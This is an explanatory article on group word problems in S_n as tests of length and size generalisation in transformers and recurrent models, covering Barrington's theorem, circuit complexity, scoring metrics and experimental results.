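# Group word problems as a test of whether neural sequence models generalise to larger instances

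## What is a group word problem, and in what ways can an instance be larger?

A group word problem is an algebra task in which the input is a sequence of elements of a group, such as a list of swaps to perform on a row of objects, and the output is their product, a single element. Machine-learning researchers use these problems to study sequence models, the kind of neural network that underlies language models. They train a model on small instances and test it on larger ones to find out whether it has learned a method that works beyond the sizes in the training data. An instance can be larger in several ways, and a model can generalise in one of these ways but not another.

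### Groups, permutations and words

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc), and the set must contain an identity element, which changes nothing, and an inverse for every element, which undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The permutations, or rearrangements, of n objects also form a group, where combining two of them means doing one after the other. This is the symmetric group S_n, which has n! elements. S_5 has 120 elements, S_10 has 3,628,800, and S_25 has about 1.55 × 10^25.

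The simplest permutation that moves anything is a transposition, which swaps two objects. Suppose five objects, A to E, start in places 1 to 5, and (1 3) means "swap whatever is now in places 1 and 3". The table shows four swaps applied in one order and then in the opposite order.

| Swap | Arrangement | Swap, reverse order | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A B C D E | start | A B C D E |
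| (1 3) | C B A D E | (1 2) | B A C D E |
| (3 5) | C B E D A | (2 4) | B D C A E |
| (2 4) | C D E B A | (3 5) | B D E A C |
| (1 2) | D C E B A | (1 3) | E D B A C |

The same four swaps give DCEBA in one order and EDBAC in the other, and no object ends in the same place. A model could do clock addition by counting how often each number occurs and ignoring the order, but counting the swaps this way would fail.

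One-line notation writes a permutation as a string of numbers. Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025), in *Learning the symmetric group*, list the object in each place, so the arrangement DCEBA becomes 43521. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, list where each object went, so the same arrangement becomes 54213. The two strings are inverses. Either convention works within an experiment, but readers comparing examples across papers can easily confuse the two.

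The list of four swaps is a word of length four. A set of elements whose products give the whole group is a set of generators. The ten possible swaps generate S_5, and so do just the four adjacent swaps, (1 2), (2 3), (3 4) and (4 5). The choice of generators affects the length of the word: reaching DCEBA takes four swaps if any two objects may trade places, and eight if only neighbours may. The worst case for n objects is n − 1 general swaps or n(n − 1)/2 adjacent ones, which is 24 or 300 for 25 objects. Generators need not be swaps. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) describes two moves that together generate the alternating group A_5, which consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. One move exchanges the first two objects and also the next two, and the other shifts the whole row one place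 to the right.

Many words lead to the same element. Doing (1 3) twice changes nothing, and (1 2)(2 3)(1 2) has the same effect as (1 3). A word has minimal length if no shorter word in the same generators equals it. Whether experimenters give a model only minimal-length words or also words with letters that cancel affects what the model has to learn.

### The decision problem and the product

Group theorists use "word problem" in a slightly different sense, for the yes-or-no question of whether a word equals the identity or, equivalently, whether two words represent the same element. Pyotr Novikov proved in 1955 that for some infinite groups with a finite description, no algorithm answers this question correctly for every word. For a finite group, one can always answer it by multiplying out the word and checking whether the result is the identity.

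In machine learning, the word problem normally means computing the product of a sequence of group elements. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) define it this way in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, but usage varies. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) calls this task "permutation composition" and uses "word problem" for deciding whether the product is the identity. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) states the problem as that identity question but scores the model on the running permutation.

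For a finite group, a method for computing a word's product can also be used to decide whether the word equals the identity, and vice versa. Given the product, it is enough to compare it with the identity. Given a test for the identity, the product can be found by trying each element g until the word followed by the inverse of g equals the identity. Computing the product is a much more informative test of a model, however. If random words in S_5 are equally likely to equal any of the 120 elements, a model that always answers "not the identity" is right 99.2% of the time, whereas a blind guess at the product is right 0.83% of the time.

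### The models and the two kinds of test

A sequence model reads and writes tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *CALT* (2025), a software library for training models on algebra, "tokenisation" is the step that turns a mathematical object into a sequence of tokens. A token might stand for one swap, or for a whole permutation as in Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, where the vocabulary needs m! tokens for S_m.

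A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, converts each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives mathematicians a similar account. Inside a block, attention brings information from other positions into each position, and a small network then transforms the result. The designer sets the number of blocks before training, so an eight-block transformer applies eight rounds of processing whether the word has ten swaps or five hundred, though each round has more positions to draw on in the longer word.

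A recurrent model reads one token at a time and uses it to update a hidden state, a vector of fixed size. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the main difference from a transformer is that a transformer has access to the whole past at every step and can recompute what it needs, whereas a recurrent model has only what its hidden state retains. For a list of swaps, the obvious thing to retain is the current arrangement, and an update rule that is correct at step 5 is then also correct at step 500. A model's design does not determine whether training will find this rule. State-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent models whose update is linear in the old state, which makes them easier to run in parallel.

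Researchers test these models in two ways. The first draws training and test examples from the same pool. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses products of two permutations in S_5, of which there are 120² = 14,400, and *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) trains on a random subset of such pairs and evaluates on the rest. The test pairs are new to the model, but they have the same length and use the same elements as the training pairs. The second, out-of-distribution (OOD) testing, draws test examples from a distribution that training did not cover, such as words twice as long as any in the training data. A model can score perfectly on the first kind of test using a method that fails on the second.

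### What can grow, or be new

The most common change is a longer word in the same group. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, trained models on words of 32 letters, where each letter is one of the ten swaps of S_5 or the identity, and tested them on words of up to 512 letters. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, adopted the same set-up with training words of at most 32 letters. They measure length in operations, which differs from the number of text tokens when a prompt describes the swaps in English. Only the number of steps grows in these tests. The letters all appear in training, and the answer is still one of the 120 elements of S_5. Long words can also be within the training distribution. Merrill and colleagues trained models on successively longer words, tested them at those same lengths, and recorded how many layers each length required.

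The number of objects can grow instead. Going from S_5 to S_6 multiplies the number of possible states by six and adds five new swaps. A model with a vocabulary for five objects also has no token for the sixth, so some researchers train a new model at each size and measure how the amount of training required grows. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this for addition modulo m, from m = 2 to m = 100, and counted the training examples that each size required. This measurement is useful, but it does not test whether a model trained on small instances generalises to larger ones.

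Petschack and colleagues avoided the vocabulary problem by fixing the vocabulary for 25 objects from the start. Each training word moved at most ten of them, while test words could move all 25. A random relabelling determined which ten could move, so every object and every swap could appear in training, but never in a word that moved more than ten objects. They describe this experiment as training on S_10 and testing on S_25.

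Every word in that experiment had the same length, 24 swaps. Each swap names two places, which makes 48 mentions in total, or an average of 4.8 per place with ten objects and 1.9 with 25. The larger instance therefore has more objects to track, but each object moves fewer times on average.

Even when the group is the same, some elements may also be missing from training, either as letters in the input or as answers. The test on 25 objects requires answers that were missing, because nearly every permutation of 25 objects moves more than ten of them, which no training answer could do. A model that writes its answer one object at a time can still assemble such a permutation from familiar tokens, but a model with one token per permutation would have to produce a token that was never correct during training.

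Finally, the group itself can be new, with a multiplication table that was not in the training data. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of each symbol from one sequence to the next, so that a model has to infer the multiplication rule from the examples it is given. Their tests included groups absent from training. An unseen group can be any size. *Deep Learning of Topological Equivalence Classes* (2026), which concerns a different problem about finite groups, trains on groups with up to 64 elements and tests on groups that are both unseen and larger.

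The number of elements in a group is a poor guide to difficulty. Merrill and colleagues compared three groups with 60 elements each, including addition on a 60-hour clock and A_5, so that any difference would come from the multiplication rule. The relevant property of the rule is solvability, which is whether the group can be built from commutative layers alone.

These changes often occur together. With minimal-length words, permutations of more objects need longer words, so a test on more objects also tests longer words. Petschack and colleagues avoided this by padding every word to the same length with swaps that cancel. Readers can't easily interpret a report that a model "generalises to larger groups" without knowing what changed between training and test and what the experimenter held constant. Success with more moving objects at a fixed length is not evidence that a model can handle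 longer words, or vice versa.

### Why researchers chose this task

A short program computes the correct answer to any instance, so nobody has to label the data by hand and the labels contain no mistakes. With eleven possible letters there are about 2 × 10^33 words of length 32, and each model that Zhang and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps saw about a million of them. A new test word will therefore almost never have appeared in training.

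Ebrahimi and colleagues add that the experimenter can set the number of states and the length of the sequence separately, without interference from language understanding or dataset quirks. General knowledge about the world does not help a model work out where the fifth object went after thirty random swaps. Using permutations loses little generality, because by Cayley's theorem every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some symmetric group.

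The task also resembles things people want language models to do. Keeping the state of a system correct through a series of updates is called state tracking, and *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) likens the permutation version to the shell game, in which someone shuffles cups with objects under them. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a document that says "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5" and so on, after which the model must say where ball 5 is. The resemblance does not show how far scores on the bare algebraic task carry over to documents, and Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that such tasks leave out much of what makes real sequences hard.

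### Ways of scoring an answer

In many experiments, the model must give the running product after every letter, which provides more guidance in training than the final product alone. A word of 512 swaps has 512 answers, which Zhang and colleagues score in three ways. Prefix-token accuracy is the share of all running products that the model gets right. Final-state accuracy is the share of words for which it gets the last product right. Whole-sequence accuracy is the share of words for which it gets every product right.

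The choice of score can change how well a model appears to generalise. On words of 512 swaps, the best of their recurrent designs averaged 91.16% on prefix tokens and 55.70% on the final state over three training runs, whose final-state results varied widely. Their ordinary transformer scored 9.33% on prefix tokens and 0.85% on the final state, which is chance level. The 9.33% need not reflect any ability at long range, because a model trained, as these were, on 32-letter words would score about the same if it got the first 44 states right and guessed the other 468.

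Whole-sequence accuracy is an even stricter measure. A model with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each running product gets all 512 right about 60% of the time. Merrill and colleagues report accuracy over the full sequence and look for the smallest number of layers with which a model exceeds 90%.

A single arrangement can also be scored either by checking each object's position and averaging the results, or by counting the answer as right only if every object is in place. Wang and colleagues use both kinds of measure. In one of their tasks the model has to name the item in one of five boxes, and chance is 20%. In another it has to get all five boxes right, and a random arrangement succeeds 0.83% of the time. A score of 20% on the first task or 0.8% on the second means that the model has learnt nothing useful at that length.

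If errors on different objects were independent, full-state accuracy would be the per-object accuracy raised to the power of the number of objects:

| Accuracy per object | Full state, 5 objects | Full state, 10 objects | Full state, 25 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 27.7% |

Real errors are not independent. If the answer is always a permutation, one misplaced object puts at least one other out of place. With 99% accuracy per object on 25 objects, full-state accuracy must then lie between 87.5% and 99%. If the model can name the same object twice, the lower limit drops to 75%.

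Li and colleagues also score partial information by checking separately whether a predicted permutation has the right parity, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Random guessing gets parity right 50% of the time. On S_5, a model that always predicted parity correctly but otherwise guessed would get the full state right only one time in 60.

The difference between per-object and full-state scores matters most when the number of objects grows, because the same per-object error rate then makes the full state wrong more often. Petschack and colleagues report close to 100% accuracy on 25 objects and define error as incorrect predictions divided by test datapoints. This is most naturally read as a full-state measure, but their model writes out the permutation one object at a time, and it is unclear from the definition whether a "prediction" is one object or all 25.

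## Why are some groups harder than others for a fixed-depth network?

For solvable groups, a transformer's fixed number of layers can be enough at any word length, because a few counts taken over the whole word determine the product. Nobody has found a fixed-depth method for non-solvable groups, such as A_5 and S_5, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

### Multiplying in S_3 by counting

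S_3, the group of all six rearrangements of three objects, is the smallest group in which order matters. Two moves generate it: a shift r, which moves the last object to the front and the others one place to the right, and a swap s of the objects in the first two places. Three shifts in a row restore the original order, as do two swaps in a row. A swap followed by a shift to the right has the same effect as a shift to the left followed by a swap. One can therefore move every swap to the end of the word, reversing a shift each time a swap passes it. A shift then counts as +1 if an even number of swaps came before it and as −1 if an odd number did.

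Here is the word s r r s r s, applied to the arrangement ABC:

| Letter | Swaps before it | Contribution to the shift | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | | B A C |
| r | 1 | −1 | C B A |
| r | 1 | −1 | A C B |
| s | 1 | | C A B |
| r | 2 | +1 | B C A |
| s | 2 | | C B A |

The shifts add up to −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the number of swaps is odd. Two shifts take ABC to BCA, and one swap then gives CBA, which matches the last row.

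The last column of the table took six steps, each depending on the one before, but a circuit can take all the counts at once. It uses threshold gates, which accept any number of inputs and output 1 if at least k of them are 1. Two such gates test whether a count is exactly k, and one more uses these results to test whether the count is even. A second block of gates finds the signed total modulo 3 in the same way. A longer word needs more gates but no more layers. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length.

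Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, extended the method to every solvable group. Suppose a group G has a normal subgroup N, which means that ana⁻¹ is in N whenever n is, for every a in G. Suppose also that every element of G is a power of one fixed element a times an element of N. Write the i-th letter of the word as a^(e_i) n_i, and let b_i be a raised to the power e_1 + … + e_i. The word then equals

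(b_1 n_1 b_1⁻¹)(b_2 n_2 b_2⁻¹) … (b_k n_k b_k⁻¹) b_k.

Every bracket lies in N, and finding the b_i takes only counting. This leaves a word in the smaller group N, and the same step applies to it. In S_3, a is the swap and N consists of the shifts. S_4 takes a few more steps. The number of steps depends on the group, not on the length of the word.

### Where the method stops

The only normal subgroups of A_5 are itself and the trivial subgroup, so its word problem cannot be reduced to one over a smaller normal subgroup. S_5 allows one such reduction, which tracks parity and leaves a word in A_5.

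One can test any group for this obstacle with commutators. The commutator of a and b is aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which equals the identity exactly when ab = ba. One takes the subgroup generated by all the group's commutators and repeats the step on each new subgroup. The group is solvable if this eventually leaves only the identity. S_3 shrinks from 6 elements to 3 and then to 1, and S_4 shrinks from 24 to 12, 4 and 1. S_5 shrinks from 120 elements to the 60 of A_5 and stays there, because the commutators of A_5 generate all of A_5, so S_5 is not solvable.

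Products in S_5 can simulate a very large class of other computations. This is a better reason to expect failure than the fact that one method fails for A_5, because another method might still work.

### Barrington's theorem

NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. It contains all of TC0.

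Barrington's construction turns such a circuit into a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and emits one of two permutations, depending on the bit. The product of these permutations is a particular 5-cycle if the circuit outputs 1 and the identity if it outputs 0.

An AND gate can be built from two 5-cycles, α = (1 2 3 4 5) and β = (1 3 5 4 2). The notation for α means that it sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and so on, with the one in place 5 going to place 1. For input bits x and y, four instructions emit α, β, α⁻¹ and β⁻¹, in that order. The first and third emit the identity e instead if x is 0, and the second and fourth emit e if y is 0.

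| x | y | Emitted word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | e e e e | e |
| 1 | 0 | α e α⁻¹ e | e |
| 0 | 1 | e β e β⁻¹ | e |
| 1 | 1 | α β α⁻¹ β⁻¹ | (1 3 2 5 4) |

The product differs from the identity only if both bits are 1. In a commutative group the last row would also give the identity, so the output would not depend on the bits. S_5 is special because the result is again a 5-cycle. Renumbering the places turns any 5-cycle into any other, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next, to any depth. In S_3 or S_4, nested commutators always equal the identity after two or three levels. A NOT gate only needs the inverse of the 5-cycle added at the end of the word, which swaps the two cases up to a change of cycle, and an OR gate can be built from ANDs and NOTs.

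Each AND gate uses the word for each of its inputs twice, once forwards and once inverted, so a circuit with d layers becomes a word of at most 4^d letters. The AND of 1,024 bits takes ten layers of two-input gates, which gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 letters, the square of the input length. Any circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a word of polynomial length.

A machine whose memory holds one of five symbols can decide whether most of its input bits are 1 by following a list of instructions of polynomial length. This was a surprise in 1986, because Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured that a machine with a constant amount of memory would need an exponentially long list. Barrington illustrates the intuition behind the conjecture with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed number of symbols and follows instructions perfectly but cannot count.

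Barrington also proved that any non-solvable group works in place of S_5. The word problem for such a group is NC1-complete, which means that it is in NC1 and that a constant-depth circuit can rewrite any problem in NC1 as words in the group. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could multiply words in S_5, such circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

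The random words used in machine-learning experiments are no easier than contrived ones if their letters can be any element of the group. To see why, take a word g_1g_2…g_k, pick random elements r_1, …, r_k, and replace the letters with g_1r_1, r_1⁻¹g_2r_2, …, r_{k−1}⁻¹g_kr_k. The new letters are independent and uniformly random, and their product is the old product times r_k. We could therefore use a circuit that was right on, say, 90% of random words to find the product of any word, by disguising the word this way several times, cancelling r_k from each answer and taking the most frequent result. The argument does not carry over directly to words made only of swaps.

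### What follows for transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate transformers of fixed depth and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is about enough to number the positions, which takes ten bits for 1,024 of them. In each transformer layer, every position scores the other positions, averages their vectors according to the scores, and passes the average through a small network. Threshold circuits can add many such numbers, multiply them and divide them in a constant number of layers. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit layers, and a fixed-depth transformer becomes a constant-depth circuit. The limit on precision matters because a single number with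 unlimited digits could store the entire word.

Together with Barrington's theorem, this implies that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with fixed depth, logarithmic precision and polynomial width multiplies words in S_5 correctly at every length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves this for non-solvable systems in general. The result leaves open whether a given transformer can handle words of 500 letters. It also applies only to a single pass through the network, so it doesn't cover a model that writes out intermediate results over many passes.

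The condition that TC0 and NC1 differ is still a conjecture. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes it as widely believed but unproven, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still assumes it. The date matters because proofs of this general kind have begun to arrive quickly. In late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Both results concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and neither implies that TC0 and NC1 differ. The second is also a reason not to rely on consensus, since Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence that the exponent was 2.

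If TC0 and NC1 were equal, constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the word problem for S_5. Transformers might still fail to learn these circuits, but circuit depth could no longer explain the failure.

### Multiplying blocks in parallel

Even without a constant-depth method, a word can be multiplied faster than one letter at a time. Because the group operation is associative, one can multiply the first two letters, the next two and so on, all simultaneously, and then multiply neighbouring results in the same way until one element remains. A word of 100 letters shrinks to 50 blocks, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes seven rounds. A word of T letters takes log2 T rounds, rounded up. Since a small fixed circuit can multiply two elements, this method puts every finite group's word problem in NC1.

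This gives only the final product. To get the running product after every letter, each position keeps the product of a block that ends there. In the first round it multiplies in the letter one place back, and in later rounds the block that ends two, four, eight places back, and so on. The block that ends at letter 100 grows like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
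| Letters covered | 99–100 | 97–100 | 93–100 | 85–100 | 69–100 | 37–100 | 1–100 |

This method, the associative scan, needs 573 multiplications for 100 letters, compared with 99 for the letter-by-letter method, but only seven have to happen one after another.

A scan suits a transformer well because attention can fetch the block from the right number of places back, and the small network after it can look up the product. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer whose depth grows with log T can track any finite-state system this way, solvable or not. They call any solution with far fewer layers than letters a shortcut. But their construction needs different weights for each input length, so it does not describe one model that works on all lengths.

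Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed this restriction by using a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same block of layers repeatedly. For an input of n letters, an eight-layer block is repeated log2 n times (rounded up), followed by nine more layers. With this design, one fixed set of weights can recognise any given regular language at any length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and the words in S_5 that equal a particular element form such a set. For a word of 100 letters, the transformer applies 8 × 7 + 9 = 65 layers.

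If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n letters, or 33 layers for 100 letters. By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for up to 64 letters, and 80 layers for up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000, which match the formula if the logarithm is not rounded up. An impossibility theorem about all lengths is therefore compatible with success at every length anyone is likely to test, provided that training finds the right weights.

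Adding width or intermediate steps is less efficient than adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if its width grows only polynomially with input length, or if it writes out only logarithmically many intermediate steps.

They also tested whether the depth that trained models need follows the theory. They trained transformers on 100 million words in A_5, of lengths up to 1,024, and recorded the last position n at which each model was at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed at 512 and the number of layers d between 6 and 24, the results fit the line d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8, so each doubling of the length required about five more layers. The line predicts that 6 layers can handle about 23 letters and 24 layers about 313. Widening a six-layer model helped much less, as each doubling of the width added only about seven letters.

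The slope is close to the construction's 4 layers per doubling, which is decent evidence that depth is the limiting factor, but weaker evidence for the exact formulas. The width line is based on only four widths, and each point is the best of several training runs. The trained models also used fewer layers than the construction, which would use 41 for 313 letters. Because the training words were as long as the test words, the experiment does not test length generalisation. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether the trained models were performing a scan.

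### A finer hierarchy

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* places solvable and non-solvable groups on a four-level scale that also covers systems that are not groups. In a group, every update has an inverse, but many everyday updates have none. For example, setting x = 4 erases the old value of x. A monoid is a set of updates with an associative operation and an identity, but the updates need not have inverses.

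Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that one can build every finite monoid from a short list of basic pieces. The pieces stand in a row, and each receives the input together with the states of the pieces before it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) compares this arrangement, loosely, to stacked network layers with skip connections. The hierarchy sorts monoids by the pieces that they need:

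| Level | Pieces | In a program | Groups at this level | Single-pass transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Cells that can be written once | let x = 4 | Only the trivial group | Fixed precision: exactly this level |
| Aperiodic | Cells that can be overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | Only the trivial group | Mixed precision: part of this level |
| Solvable | Also counters modulo a prime | x = x + 5, modulo some number | Clock addition, S_3, S_4 | Logarithmic precision, hard attention: exactly this level if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
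| General finite | Also non-commutative simple groups, such as A_5 | Exchange x and y | A_5, S_5 and every larger S_n | None of fixed depth if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Swapping values among four or fewer variables generates only S_4 or a smaller group, and these are all solvable, so a programming example needs at least five variables to reach the last level.

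The last column depends on how the theorist models arithmetic. Fixed precision means the number of bits never grows with the input. Mixed precision lets it grow only for the sums inside attention. Ordinary softmax attention gives every position some weight, while averaging hard attention, an idealisation, divides all the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

The new transformer theorem in the 2026 paper is about hard attention with logarithmic precision. One layer can implement an overwritable cell, eight layers can implement a counter modulo any prime, and stacks of these blocks can handle any solvable monoid. If TC0 and NC1 differ, these transformers cannot handle any non-solvable monoid. Softmax attention with logarithmic precision is closer to real models and has the same upper limit, but nobody knows whether it can handle every solvable monoid.

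Layer counts show roughly when solvability allows a shallower network. S_3 breaks into a counter modulo 2 and one modulo 3, so this construction takes 16 layers. S_4 needs three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3, or 32 layers. The general scan, which also works for S_5, uses 29 layers for 64 letters and 33 for 65. For S_4, the constant-depth construction is therefore shallower only for words longer than 64 letters. Neither construction is known to be the best possible, but the comparison suggests that short words are a poor test for a difference between S_4 and S_5.

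No group with more than one element is aperiodic, because repeating a move that has an inverse eventually brings back the starting position. The first two rows therefore imply that a softmax transformer with fixed or mixed precision cannot solve any non-trivial group's word problem at every length. This limit, which discussions of S_5 tend to miss, applies to parity (the two-element group) and S_3 as well as S_5, and it does not depend on TC0 and NC1 being different.

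Real models have a fixed number of bits, so logarithmic precision describes them only up to the input length that their numbers can count to. What a model can recognise also depends on details of its arithmetic. Fixed-precision softmax attention can recognise some aperiodic languages beyond the first level if it adds floating-point numbers from left to right, rounding as it goes. Everything it recognises is still within the second level, so it cannot solve the word problem of any non-trivial group. Some recurrent models can reach the fourth level with a fixed number of layers, depending on the matrices that update their state.

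### Which tasks should carry over to longer words?

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Researchers have also tried to predict whether training on short inputs will find weights that work on long ones. This work builds on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, whose basic operations correspond to a transformer's attention and position-by-position network. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. They reasoned that a task with such a program has a simple solution that is the same for short and long inputs, and that training is more likely to find a simple solution.

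"Short program" is a loose criterion because people can disagree about which operations to allow. C-RASP makes it more exact by specifying the operations. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, and can add and compare such counts. For example, it can check whether a string has had more opening than closing brackets so far. C-RASP has the same expressive power as mixed-precision softmax transformers, and falls strictly within the aperiodic level.

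C-RASP cannot compute parity, even though it is a language built for counting. A C-RASP program can count the swaps in a word, but it can only compare the result with other counts or constants. To recognise an even number, it would have to test for 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without end. The threshold circuit for S_3 avoids this problem by having more gates for longer words, whereas a C-RASP program has to be the same for all lengths.

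*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that membership in C-RASP predicts, better than any earlier criterion, which regular languages transformers generalise on. It also notes that neither simple groups nor overwritable cells are expressible in C-RASP. By this criterion, an ordinary transformer trained on short group words should fail on much longer ones for every non-trivial group, solvable or not. Solvability might still affect how well the model learns the lengths in its training data. Failure on long words in S_5 would be consistent with both the C-RASP account and one based on solvability. Distinguishing the two requires tests on S_3, S_4 or parity, where logarithmic precision permits a solution but C-RASP does not.

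### When the number of objects grows

All of the above holds the group fixed while words get longer. S_n is non-solvable for every n ≥ 5, so the word problem for any such fixed n is NC1-complete. Going from 5 objects to 25 therefore keeps the problem in the same complexity class but makes it harder in practice. A network could conceivably memorise the multiplication table of S_5, but the table for S_25 would have more than 10^50 entries, so a model that multiplies in S_25 has to work object by object.

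Complexity theory can treat the number of objects as a variable only if it grows without limit. For this case, Cook and McKenzie (1987) proved in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space* that multiplying n permutations of n objects is complete for logarithmic space. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, not counting the read-only input. So little memory is enough because the computer can follow one object at a time, remembering only the object's current place and which permutation comes next.

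The other half of the proof shows that permutation products can encode any logarithmic-space computation. Cook and McKenzie reduce such a computation to the question of whether two nodes in a graph without loops are connected. They then label both ends of every edge. One permutation moves each label to the next edge at the same node, and another swaps the labels at the two ends of each edge. A word that alternates these two permutations traces a walk around the graph, and the walk from one node reaches the other exactly when the two are connected.

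Logarithmic space contains NC1, and Cook and McKenzie noted that nobody had proved it to be larger. In *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication*, Immerman and Landau show that the word problem remains NC1-complete for S_5, and complete for logarithmic space for S_n with growing n, even under a much weaker kind of translation, in which each bit of the translated problem depends on at most one bit of the original.

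Depth that grows logarithmically is still enough in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer of this depth can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, and following an object from place to place is a problem of this type. Their construction needs n³ blank padding tokens for a graph with n nodes. With 25 places and 24 swaps, the graph has a node for every place at every step, or 625 in all, so the construction would need about 244 million padding tokens, which is too many to be practical.

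How permutations are written also matters once n can grow. The permutation that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 1, and exchanges 2 and 5, can be written as a list of where each object goes, 45132, or as cycles, (1 4 3)(2 5). To find one entry of a product of two permutations in list form, one looks up where the first sends the object and then where the second sends it from there. Writing the product as cycles requires following a chain that may run through all n objects before it closes. Cook and McKenzie show that multiplying two permutations is in NC1 if the answer is a list, but complete for logarithmic space if it must be in cycles. For a product of n permutations, the problem is complete for logarithmic space in either form.

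Immerman and Landau remark that the complexity of such problems usually does not depend on the encoding, provided it is chosen with common sense. But mathematicians would consider both lists and cycles sensible ways to write permutations, and asking a model for cycles sets it a harder task than asking for a list.

The hardness result for growing n applies only when the number of permutations grows too. Cook and McKenzie observe that for any fixed number of permutations, the product in list form stays in NC1 however many objects there are. The experiment by Petschack and colleagues used a fixed number, with 24 swaps per word whether 10 objects could move or 25. Following an object through such a word takes at most 24 steps, or five rounds of a scan, for any number of objects. The theorem about logarithmic space therefore gives no reason to expect a fixed-depth model to fail on that test.

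## Do transformers trained on short words solve longer ones?

Usually they do not. Given enough layers and examples, ordinary transformers can learn to solve group words of the lengths they train on, but their accuracy drops on longer words, often to chance. This happens with parity and addition modulo 5, whose groups are solvable, as well as with S_5, so the circuit limits on non-solvable groups cannot be the whole explanation.

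### Shallow transformers at a single length

In 2022 Liu and colleagues trained transformers resembling GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 finite-state systems, some of which generate A_5 and S_5. Every input had 100 letters, and the model had to give the state after each letter. Each model was trained on at most a million of the more than 10^30 possible inputs, so it could not succeed by memorising them. For every system, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new inputs of 100 letters.

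Harder systems needed more layers. On the hardest task in their table, presumably S_5, Liu and colleagues report 7.9% accuracy with one layer, 28.4% with six, 51.8% with eight, 97.2% with twelve and 99.9% with sixteen. Training was also unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as training continued. The reported accuracies are the best of 20 runs, so they show that training can find a good solution, but not that it usually does.

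These models did much worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In the parity task, the model must say whether a string of 0s and 1s has had an even or odd number of 1s so far. On average, half the letters in the training strings were 1s. The more Liu and colleagues changed this share at test time, the further accuracy fell. They suspected that the model counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is even. It would learn this lookup only for counts that occur in the training strings, and accuracy was indeed lower on strings with unusual counts.

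Longer strings would cause the same problem. Fewer than one in a thousand random 100-letter strings contain more than 65 ones, but a typical 200-letter string contains about 100. A model whose lookup table only covers counts up to the seventies would fail on the longer string, even though both letters appeared in training.

Liu and colleagues tested transformers on parity and on a task with nested brackets, using inputs longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply, while an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, stayed perfect. Liu and colleagues did not run this test on A_5 or S_5, but Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on 32-letter words in S_5, and it was at chance on the final state after 512 letters.

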